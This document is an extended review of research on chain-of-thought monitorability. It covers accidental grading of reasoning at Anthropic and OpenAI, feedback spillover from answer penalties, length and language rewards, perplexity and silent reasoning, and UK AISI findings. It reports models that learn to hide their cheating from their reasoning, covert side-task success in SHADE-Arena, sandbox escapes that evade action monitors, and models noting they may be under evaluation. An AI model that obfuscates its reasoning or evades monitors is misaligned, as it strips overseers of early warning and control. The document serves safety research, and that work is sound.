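OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally broken their own rules against grading the chain of thought. Training uses many kinds of tasks, each with a program or model that computes the reward. If that grader receives the whole transcript instead of just the result, it can grade the chain of thought without anyone intending it.

Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 report that a technical error had let the reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to a preference model, which is trained to judge which responses people would like. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

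Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one check, it replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is good evidence that the model was not using a private code in mathematics, but the check can't detect reasoning that the model left out. In SHADE-Arena, a test where a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, success in runs with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error affected this kind of ability, but the rise could have other causes.

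Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents of this kind. In one, a separate technical error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

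Redwood thinks the larger error would have been easy to catch. It suggests that someone should have looked at 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of episodes contain the error, the chance that all 100 examples miss it is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024

or about 1 in 4,000. This assumes that the examples are representative and that the person checking knows what to look for. For an error in 0.01% of samples, the same check would fail about 99% of the time. Redwood also proposes an automatic test in which a program changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes with it. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it is guessing about how Anthropic organises its work.

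In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later reported that a new automated scan of its training runs had found the same mistake in GPT-5.4 Thinking, in the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and in the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, but not in GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

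After OpenAI showed it an advance draft, Redwood Research published an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). The accidental grading involved graders that were language models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories, or complete runs through a task.

OpenAI first checked whether access to the reasoning had changed the graders' scores. A grader with access to the chain of thought agreed with one without it about as often as two graders without access agreed when given slightly different prompts. OpenAI also found that its monitorability score had stayed roughly constant during the affected training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, it ran experiments that deliberately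 put pressure on particular features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The amounts of pressure it tried changed those features little, and all but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. But small effects could still have gone unnoticed. If two graders disagree 3% of the time merely because of their prompts, the comparison can't reveal that access to the reasoning changed another 1% of scores. Redwood guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens. In that case, changed scores would have affected up to

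0.01 × 0.015 × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

Redwood thinks this could be more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how quickly monitorability breaks down has used. OpenAI knows the true scale of its training but treats it as a commercial secret.

The monitorability score could also miss a narrow change. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had originally mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected trajectories, or 15 of every million trajectories overall, and the grader had given those a lower score. (Redwood's post says 150 per million because of a multiplication error.) The model might then have learned to stop mentioning this desire while reasoning as before about everything else, leaving the overall score unchanged. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

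Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something like this. Even if it had, Redwood thought the chain of thought would probably still reveal any attempt by the model to do something damaging. Developers would mainly have lost an early warning that the model had bad aims, and later models trained on its output might also learn to leave such aims out of their reasoning. Redwood added that its conclusion required considerable trust in OpenAI. The published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of selective reporting.

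### What the companies reported next

Anthropic's problem had shrunk by August 2026 but had not gone away. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the newer models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to a summary on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of episodes. Its new controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

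In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated that the company was "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading pressure had acted on Astra's chain of thought. This is a weaker claim than saying that no grader ever saw the reasoning, but it is probably more honest given the earlier accidents.

Astra was nevertheless substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also had much more control over its reasoning, and, unlike in earlier models, this control grew markedly during reinforcement learning. If OpenAI is right about the grading, something else caused the change. Redwood had already warned that outsiders and company staff could focus too much on accidental grading, since training on a model's answers or on text from earlier models may well do more damage. OpenAI is also quite confident that changes to Astra's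 architecture did not cause the increase in control. OpenAI found that the increase accompanied Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning, but it had not yet found the cause.

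## How rewards on answers, length and language change the reasoning

Indirect pressure occurs when a reward computed on something other than the chain of thought, usually the answer, changes the reasoning as a side effect. Rewards for short reasoning, or for reasoning in one language, count as direct pressure because a program computes them from the chain of thought, but they concern only its form. Developers mostly use these rewards for reasons unrelated to oversight.

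### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

Models tend to be more open in their reasoning than in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that open models acknowledged hints more often while thinking than in the reply that followed. Many developers would like the training that shapes replies to leave the reasoning alone. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, its reward for helpfulness judged only the final summary. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on the model, says this was to limit interference with the reasoning. (Its reward for harmlessness did read the reasoning.)

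Grading only the reply protects the reasoning less than it seems to, because the grading can also affect the reasoning. Marks and colleagues named this effect feedback spillover, and *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes two ways it can happen.

Parametric spillover happens because a model uses the same weights to produce its reasoning and its reply. Training that makes the model less likely to write "I used the leaked answer" in its reply may also make it less likely to write that sentence in its chain of thought.

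Conditional spillover happens because the model writes its reply after its reasoning and bases the reply partly on it. Suppose a model cheats in every run. It admits this in its reply 80% of the time when its chain of thought mentions the cheating, but only 10% of the time when it doesn't. If training deducts one point for each admission in the reply, runs whose reasoning mentions the cheating lose 0.8 points on average, while the other runs lose 0.1. Training therefore makes the model mention the cheating less often in its reasoning, even though no grader has ever read that reasoning.

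Drori and colleagues raised this problem in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025). A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks* (2026), tested whether the effect carries over to tasks outside the training set. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as incorrect scores from a grader. The instructions said to ignore the leak, but the models were rewarded for giving the answer it pointed to. A second model penalised any mention of this, either in the chain of thought or only in the summary for the user.

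Penalising only the summary taught the models to hide their cheating. They kept using the leaks but left them out of their reasoning, and did the same on types of task they had not trained on. In one medical example, a user wrongly believed essential oils were the right treatment for a burn. In its reasoning, the model pretended to be unsure about basic first aid, then agreed with the user.

The experiment made it easy for the models to hide their use of the leaks, because they could exploit them without any written reasoning and the summary penalty was stricter than the one on the chain of thought. The published graphs also show the clearest of four training runs. The results show that spillover can happen, but give little idea of how often it happens in commercial training. Even so, they mean that a rule against grading the chain of thought, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, can't guarantee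 that the reasoning stays informative.

### Two ways to keep the penalty away

Drori and colleagues propose two repairs. The first uses separate models for thinking and answering, so that a penalty on the answer changes only the weights of the model that wrote it. Schulz credits this idea to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In the version Schulz describes, a "mind" reads the question and writes the chain of thought. Another model, which isn't trained, paraphrases that text, and a "mask" reads the question and the paraphrase and writes the answer.

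The other repair, reward targeting, applies each reward only to the tokens it concerns:

reasoning tokens: task reward

answer tokens: task reward − penalty on the answer

In the cheating example, open and silent chains of thought would then earn the same reward, so training would no longer favour silence.

Each repair blocks a different route. If the two models share a single reward, the reasoning model is still rewarded for writing text that leads to a clean-looking answer. If one model does both jobs under targeted rewards, its shared weights can still let the penalty affect its reasoning. To block both routes, a developer would need to combine the repairs.

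Training several models takes more computing power, as Schulz points out, and keeping some of them frozen limits how much the whole system can improve. If none is frozen, the models may learn a private code together. Reward targeting needs no extra model, but it removes feedback that a developer might want the reasoning to have. For example, when a user asks for instructions to make a poison, an ordinary penalty can teach the model to decide on a refusal while it is still reasoning. A targeted penalty applies only to the answer, so the model has to learn to refuse there, even when its reasoning already contains the recipe.

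Schulz noted in 2025 that few training techniques for preserving the chain of thought had been tested empirically. The LessWrong post, published in 2026, did not test either repair and lists which repairs work most reliably as an open question.

### Paying models to think less

Reasoning gets longer as it gets better. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, almost entirely on whether its answers were right, and its accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Over the same run its responses grew steadily longer, although nobody had asked for that, and DeepSeek eventually raised the length limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Every token costs money and adds to the user's wait, so developers have a strong incentive to reward brevity.

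A reward for shorter reasoning might make models drop steps a monitor needs, or shorten them beyond recognition, as in the Google DeepMind experiment with coin flips. But *Reasoning under pressure* (2025), by MacDermott, Wei, Djoneva and Ward, found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. Its models gamed the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter would probably count a long passage as very short.

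Both studies used a single kind of length penalty. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three:

- ThinkPrune cuts off each response at a fixed number of tokens and grades what is left. Responses that already fit are under no pressure to get shorter.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and subtracts a penalty for missing it in either direction. The researchers tested the trained models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
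- A group length penalty (GLP) compares several responses to the same problem. Correct ones earn more if they are short for the group, and incorrect ones never gain from being short.

The researchers applied these methods to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, using 2,223 competition mathematics problems. Counting each of the three L1 targets separately, they had 15 settings to compare with the original models.

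They measured faithfulness by how well the chain of thought helps someone predict what the model will do next. A predictor, itself an AI model, sees a question and the model's answer, and has to guess how the model will answer a similar question. The questions might describe two patients who differ only in their genetic risk of diabetes. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that disappear when it can also read the chain of thought behind the first answer. For the original Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.8%, so the score was

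(0.778 − 0.683) / (1 − 0.683) ≈ 0.30

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. L1 shortened Olmo's reasoning by about 70% and lowered its score from 38% to 21%. But ThinkPrune cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% without lowering the score, and GLP cut it by 65% while the score rose slightly.

In most of the settings where faithfulness fell, over half of the loss came from the models becoming less consistent. The original Olmo relied on blood glucose to predict diabetes, answering yes for every patient with a diabetic level and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes for 91% of the patients with diabetic levels, about half of those with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal ones. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer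 followed glucose reliably. No chain of thought could make such a model easy to predict, so whether all of this should count as a loss of faithfulness is debatable. Some of it probably should, because when the change to the question also changed the model's answer, the chain of thought became a worse guide to the answer in 10 of the 15 settings.

Monitorability held up better in a test of whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a model had adjusted its answer to suit the user's views. No trained model's g-mean2 fell by more than 0.08, even when its chain of thought was 70% shorter. Mentioning that the user leans left takes only a sentence, and even very short chains of thought often began with such a sentence.

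In a second test, the researchers added a misleading remark to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Monitorability scores usually dropped by 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target they dropped by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. Some models stopped mentioning the remark. Others still mentioned it, but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion supposedly reached on clinical grounds, which gives a monitor little reason for suspicion. Several of the Olmo and Qwen3-4B versions also became easier to mislead, which the score doesn't measure.

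These losses depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning from its original length than on how short the reasoning ended up. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A developer who wants cheaper reasoning might therefore do less damage by trimming only the longest responses than by pushing every response towards a very low target. However, Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested small models on short questions. They could not test long agentic tasks with hidden objectives because even models with 32 billion parameters failed at those too often.

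### DeepSeek's payment for readable text

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first had the model imitate thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning, then added a reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

On an English task, a chain of thought with 90 English words out of 100 would get a score of 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

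To test the reward's effect, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without it. Without the reward, the model's reasoning mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept this mixing under control, with about the same results in mathematics and slightly worse results in coding. DeepSeek accepted this small monitorability tax because people prefer text they can read, and did not present the reward as a safety measure.

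Like the reward for capital letters in the DeepMind framework, this reward is roughly orthogonal to the task. Its effect on performance may vary a good deal. *PolyMath* (2025), a multilingual math benchmark, found that R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, tended to be more accurate in languages where they kept less consistently to the language of the question. But *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that confining reasoning to Latin or Chinese script could improve performance, in some cases by as much as 110%. A model that reasons best in English may lose accuracy if it has to reason in Thai, while a model that drifts between scripts may gain from keeping to the right script.

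The reward also improves readability less than its name suggests, because it is based on a count of words, whether or not they make sense. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) found that R1, despite this training, often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters before giving a coherent answer. R1-Zero and QwQ did the same, while Anthropic's Claude models were more legible.

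Cruder versions of the language reward are easier to game. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined a method that combines a pass-or-fail reward from a language detector, run on the whole response, with a reward from a stronger model that judges the reasoning. The trained model often wrote poor text full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. DeepSeek's formula would resist this trick better, since every foreign word lowers the score.

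Open models still switch languages while reasoning. According to *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Olmo-3-7B seldom keeps its reasoning in Chinese on Chinese problems, whether easy or hard. This is inconvenient for Chinese readers, but a monitor that reads both languages would miss little.

### When rewarding only the result helps

Outcome-based training does not always make reasoning less informative. In the two large training runs that OpenAI studied, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, investigated when such gains appear. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from R1, for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or mixtures of these. The reward depended only on task success and correct formatting. In the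 main tests, the researchers gave the models misleading hints and checked whether a monitor could detect the hints' influence.

The gains depended heavily on the training data. Averaged over the two models, the best score in the first 300 steps was 0.17 above the starting point for instruction following, 0.11 for mathematics and for code, and 0.06 for science. After step 300, most kinds of data added little, and the mathematics models never returned to their earlier peak. Training on all the data together added the most in this later period, another 0.09. Taking the best score from several checkpoints somewhat inflates all the early gains.

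In instruction-following tasks, the model must meet requirements that a program can check. These tasks may help because they train the model to attend closely to everything in the prompt. Adding 600 steps of them after 600 steps on the other subjects raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model. This was slightly better than training on everything at once, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800. Training on instruction following alone made the smaller model substantially worse at its tasks.

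The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. Models that were easier to monitor on science questions also tended to be easier to monitor on code and general knowledge, but this held less well for mathematics. After training on science, Qwen3-4B became slightly harder to monitor on science and much harder to monitor on code and tests of sandbagging. Becoming more capable did not reliably make a model easier to monitor.

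Xiong and colleagues also found that as monitorability rose, the models' writing became more predictable, and both the reasoning and the answer drew more on the prompt. The answer's attention to the reasoning tended to fall. A model could therefore score well just by noticing and mentioning the hint in the prompt, even if its answer depends no more on its reasoning than before. The researchers warn of a "false sense of monitorability".

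To check, they altered the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and observed whether the answer changed to match. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores for Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, the results agreed with the scores in mathematics but varied elsewhere. The scores are also noisy. They include every question on which the hint had a positive measured effect, and that effect was often measured from only four runs with the hint. Guan and colleagues corrected this kind of selection in OpenAI's sandbagging test.

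The difficulty of the training problems also affected monitorability. After 400 steps on easy mathematics problems, the smaller model's average monitorability score was 0.39, compared with 0.21 after the same training on hard ones. The researchers suggest that a model which rarely finds the right answer gets too little reward to develop consistent habits. Allowing longer responses during training lowered the average score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192. This does not contradict OpenAI's results, because OpenAI compared how long models reasoned when answering, whereas this experiment changed the limit during training.

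Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured the causal importance and sufficiency of its reasoning before and after training. To measure causal importance, they cut off the chain of thought at each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared its confidence in its eventual answer with its confidence after the full text. If the two are the same from the start, the model had in effect settled on the answer before it began to reason. To measure sufficiency, they asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without the question. If its two answers match, the reasoning contains enough information to reach that answer without the question.

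Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. In one task, a series of changes to a grid of numbers, the model could become more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids.

The likely explanation is that the model did not need to reason in text on many of these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained another copy of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this copy did as well as the reasoning version or slightly better. On the others, the reasoning version was ahead by an average of 18 percentage points. Outcome-based training rewards whatever produces right answers, so it does not push the model to rely on the text when it can succeed without it.

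Larger models can do much better on this kind of test. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared 16 models and found that individual reasoning steps were necessary to the answer 74–88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. For two R1 models, the figure was over 90% in mathematics but no more than 40% in judging whether a text was positive or negative. Most other models' steps mattered far less. The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, but this is hard to establish by comparing finished models, which differ in many other ways. The two R1 models also have 32 and 70 billion parameters, the same sizes as versions DeepSeek made by training other companies' models to imitate R1's output. They may therefore have learned to reason this way without any reinforcement learning of their own.

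## How scale and training data weaken the chain of thought

A model can become harder to monitor even if its developer applies no reward to the chain of thought. Pretraining makes a model better at predicting text, and a better predictor can often do more reasoning in one pass through its layers, so it needs to write less of it down. Training data can also change how a model reasons in text, especially when other models wrote it.

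OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of model-generated data affect what models can do without writing out a chain of thought (no-CoT capability) and how well they can control what they write in one (CoT controllability). Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase CoT controllability.

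OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can avoid a word on request may never hide anything unprompted. So both measures could rise for some time before monitors missed more than they do now.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. Researchers run the model over text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

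perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. On average, it is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pretraining lowers the logarithm of perplexity, which is called the pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text. Reinforcement learning comes later and does not affect it.

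A model with lower perplexity may do more reasoning without writing it down, because human writing skips steps. A forum post may give an arithmetic problem and then the answer, without the working. The model must predict the first token of that answer in one forward pass, so pretraining favours doing as much of the calculation as possible within that pass. But a model also lowers its perplexity by learning more facts or getting better at spelling and style, and those gains do little to help it do a long calculation without writing out the steps.

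Models may also learn to reason silently only at larger scales. The 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* tests silent reasoning with seven short sentences. Three state someone's birth year, three say that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last asks for a person's birth year. The model has to work out who shares that person's birth year and then recall the year, without writing down the intermediate name. No model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The transformers of that size reached about 50%, but only when the prompt contained no background text. When the question took a single step, every model scored at least 99.1% without background text.

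The leading models are far larger, so this result doesn't show what they can do. But it suggests that a model can become quite good at predicting text before it can take even two reasoning steps without writing them out, so a trend found in large models may not hold for small ones.

*Physics of Language Models* also notes that a model can combine silent and written steps. A model that takes two steps per pass could in principle reason twice as deep as one that takes a single step, with a chain of thought of the same length. On a problem with 12 steps, it might write down only six intermediate results. A monitor could probably reconstruct missing arithmetic, but it would have more trouble reconstructing a decision about whom to deceive.

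### Testing the link with perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published a graph of the perplexity of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets it as showing that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large.

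If that reading is right, it helps explain why monitoring looked so promising in 2025. OpenAI's models were improving largely by learning to reason at length in text, which gave monitors more to read. Newer models also improve by doing more in each pass. But the graph doesn't settle the matter. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape may be an artifact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of unseen text.

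OpenAI's lifecycle study found that lower perplexity goes with higher no-CoT capability. In December, draganover gathered further evidence for this relationship and argued that lower perplexity "reliably" lets models do more work without verbalising their reasoning. The post includes a check on 25 open models and estimates that an internal OpenAI model can silently do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continues, models would manage hour-long tasks in 2027. (These figures come from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post.)

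The correlation alone can't show that better prediction causes the increase. Developers usually lower perplexity by making models larger, and larger models often have more layers, which allow more consecutive steps of computation without writing them out, regardless of perplexity. Newer models also tend to have both lower perplexity and better post-training.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), shows how much the later training can matter. Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures overall capability, from two things: the perplexity of its pretrained version and its release date. The two together predicted the scores well, with an R² of 0.90. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points for each year of later release. The best open models improved by 13.3 points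 a year overall, so the share of that pace that remained at fixed perplexity was

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 0.52

The uncertainty is wide, from 35% to 75%. The scores are also for reasoning models, so some of the gain at fixed perplexity may come from better use of written reasoning, which a monitor can read. Running the same analysis on no-CoT capability would test draganover's claim. If release date still predicted that capability well at fixed perplexity, something other than text prediction would be making models better at silent reasoning.

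Architecture is one likely influence on silent reasoning. Barlark reports that draganover fitted the trend without OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models and found GPT-6 Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another. OpenAI's own fitted line includes Astra, which makes the model look closer to the trend. Developers could therefore improve silent reasoning without lowering perplexity further.

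OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* comes closest to an experiment on scale. It found that smaller models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor than equally capable larger ones. All the models had the same reinforcement learning, so differences in later training can't explain the result, but model size still could. Researchers could separate the effect of size from that of perplexity by training two models of identical design on different amounts of text, then testing both with no written reasoning.

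Comparing perplexity between companies is even harder because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a certain word a probability of 1/16. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into four, their perplexities on that word are 4 and 2, although they predicted it equally well. Ivanov corrected for this with a measure that does not depend on the tokens. But a developer could also distort the number on purpose. As Ivanov points out, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

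Outsiders also have trouble measuring silent reasoning because some companies don't let users turn reasoning off completely. According to Barlark, draganover excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the test samples and, for the other models, marked any sample with reasoning as wrong. This could make some models look worse at silent reasoning than they are.

Better pretraining probably raises no-CoT capability, because the mechanism is sound and several kinds of comparison support it. This evidence does not show how much monitorability falls for a given drop in perplexity. A model that becomes able to solve an hour-long mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning might skip most of its working, or it might attempt harder problems and write as much as before.

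### Why reinforcement learning points both ways

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. This seems to contradict its own result from March 2026, when the small open model Olmo-3-7B lost most of that control while training on mathematics. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* reports that control also fell after reasoning training in four model families. Astra's control, however, grew during reinforcement learning.

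Both results can be correct, because reinforcement learning covers many kinds of training. The Olmo run rewarded right answers to mathematics problems, regardless of whether the model followed instructions about style. A commercial run may include tasks where a model must meet a long list of requirements, and the habit of checking each one could carry over to the chain of thought. Xiong and colleagues found that the subject of the training problems strongly affected monitorability, so it may well affect controllability too.

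Part of the March result may also have come from fixed habits, such as always starting with the same words, which Van Deventer and colleagues identified. Training on one narrow subject could strengthen such habits, and more varied training could weaken them. In that case, the low scores of early 2026 would have depended on how developers trained their models and would be weaker evidence of a lasting limit.

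A third possibility is that the two proxies are connected, and better pretraining raises controllability indirectly by letting models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. When a model has to pass long calculations through its text, the wording can't vary freely because the next step depends on it. Once the model can do those calculations silently, more of the text is free to vary. Models in the March study had less control when they reasoned for longer, and Astra gained control along with its ability to work without writing. This explanation could hold even if the increase in controllability showed up only during reinforcement learning.

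OpenAI could test these explanations by starting from one pretrained model and varying only the tasks used in reinforcement learning, then repeating the experiment with a better pretrained model. The results would matter to developers because they can change the mix of training tasks fairly easily, but would give up a great deal if they stopped improving pretraining.

### Learning from text that models wrote

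Model-generated data can include worked solutions, records of agents using software, and whole chains of thought. A new model trained to predict this text learns its reasoning style along with its subject matter. This can happen without any reward, so a developer could follow a strict rule against grading the chain of thought and still pass on reasoning that an earlier model had learned under training pressure.

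Filtering training transcripts can weaken the chain of thought. Anthropic, for example, has filtered transcripts for supervised training. Suppose an earlier model mentions in 5% of its transcripts that it might be cheating, and a developer deletes those transcripts before training the next model on the rest. The new model may learn to cheat less, because many of the cheating runs are gone. But if the earlier model also cheated in some runs without mentioning it, those runs remain in the data, and the new model can learn from them to cheat silently.

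Editing can have a similar effect. If developers rewrite chains of thought to follow instructions or look tidy, training on them gives the next model practice at shaping its reasoning. In Nishimura-Gasparian's experiment, training on 240 examples of compliant reasoning tripled the average controllability of four open models. A large training set could contain that many by accident.

Model-written text could also weaken the natural language prior that Korbak and colleagues rely on. If one model uses a word oddly and the next learns from its transcripts, the odd usage can survive, and further reinforcement learning can build on it. A monitor trained mostly on human text might then misread the word. A monitor trained on the same model-written data might read it correctly, but people would find its work harder to check.

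Model-generated data could equally improve monitorability. A developer could choose transcripts in which the reasoning is complete and easy to follow. OpenAI found only that such data can increase controllability, and a model with more control might use it to reason more clearly. The effect on monitorability depends on what is in the data, which companies rarely publish.

### What the UK institute sees across generations

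AISI tests leading models before release, so it can compare models from several companies. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

In AISI's tests of silent mathematics, GPT-6 Astra's time of about 40 minutes was nearly seven times the previous best. But Astra reportedly has a new kind of architecture, so the jump is weak evidence of how fast ordinary scaling raises silent ability. The tasks also differ from those behind draganover's 25-minute estimate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

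AISI also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off computer environments). Recent models evaded a monitor with access only to their actions more often than earlier models did. This makes losing readable reasoning more serious, because monitoring actions is the obvious alternative to reading the reasoning. AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

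AISI explicitly instructed the models, so a model that escaped a sandbox may not have been inclined to do so without those instructions. Still, the same trend in several separate abilities is stronger evidence than a rise in any one of them. OpenAI's study, which used its own measures, is consistent with that trend.

AISI had predicted much of this in May 2026. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the institute interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. The paper's central claim is that oversight works today because of features that AI systems happen to have, such as reasoning in readable text. Developers did not design these features for oversight and may lose them while pursuing other goals.

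The report also describes ways monitorability can decline that perplexity and controllability don't capture. As models take on tasks that are harder for people to understand, fewer readers may be able to judge a chain of thought, even if it stays complete and honest. Models may also come to reason with concepts that people don't have, although the experts disagreed about how far this will go and how much it would matter. A second model usually does the monitoring, so anything that makes that model less reliable reduces monitorability, even if the first model's reasoning hasn't changed.

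*Loss of Oversight* also warns that if future agents store memories as lists of numbers, or keep updating their weights while in use, a monitor could read the whole chain of thought and still miss the information that led to a decision. For example, an agent might write "use the approach from last week" when no readable record of that approach exists. Current agents mostly store notes and exchange messages in text.

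### When models read about monitoring

Researchers publish their monitoring methods, including the prompts they give to monitors and examples of reasoning that exposed a model's misbehavior. Much of this writing is on the open web, where developers collect pretraining data. A model could learn from it that people read chains of thought, and perhaps which phrases attract attention. Many articles and stories also describe AI systems that hide their plans, and a model trained to predict such text may become more likely to imitate those systems in a similar situation.

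Some evidence suggests that training text can reduce monitorability without any reward. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) made one of their test models harder to monitor through synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents so that it absorbs what they describe. This training was deliberate and concentrated, whereas articles about monitoring make up a tiny part of an ordinary pretraining set, and later training may remove any effect they have.

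In OpenAI's March 2026 tests, models that knew about monitoring had only slightly more control over their reasoning. Their control was poor to begin with, so they could make little use of that knowledge. It could matter more in a model like Astra, which has much more control over its chain of thought.

Recent models think about being tested. AISI reports that in 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Public descriptions of such evaluations may have contributed, but a capable model could also infer that it is being tested from an artificial scenario, or learn to recognize tests from those it met during training. Researchers could see the model's suspicion because it wrote it down. If the figure were much lower for a later model, they would have to find out whether that model had stopped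 suspecting a test or had only stopped mentioning it.

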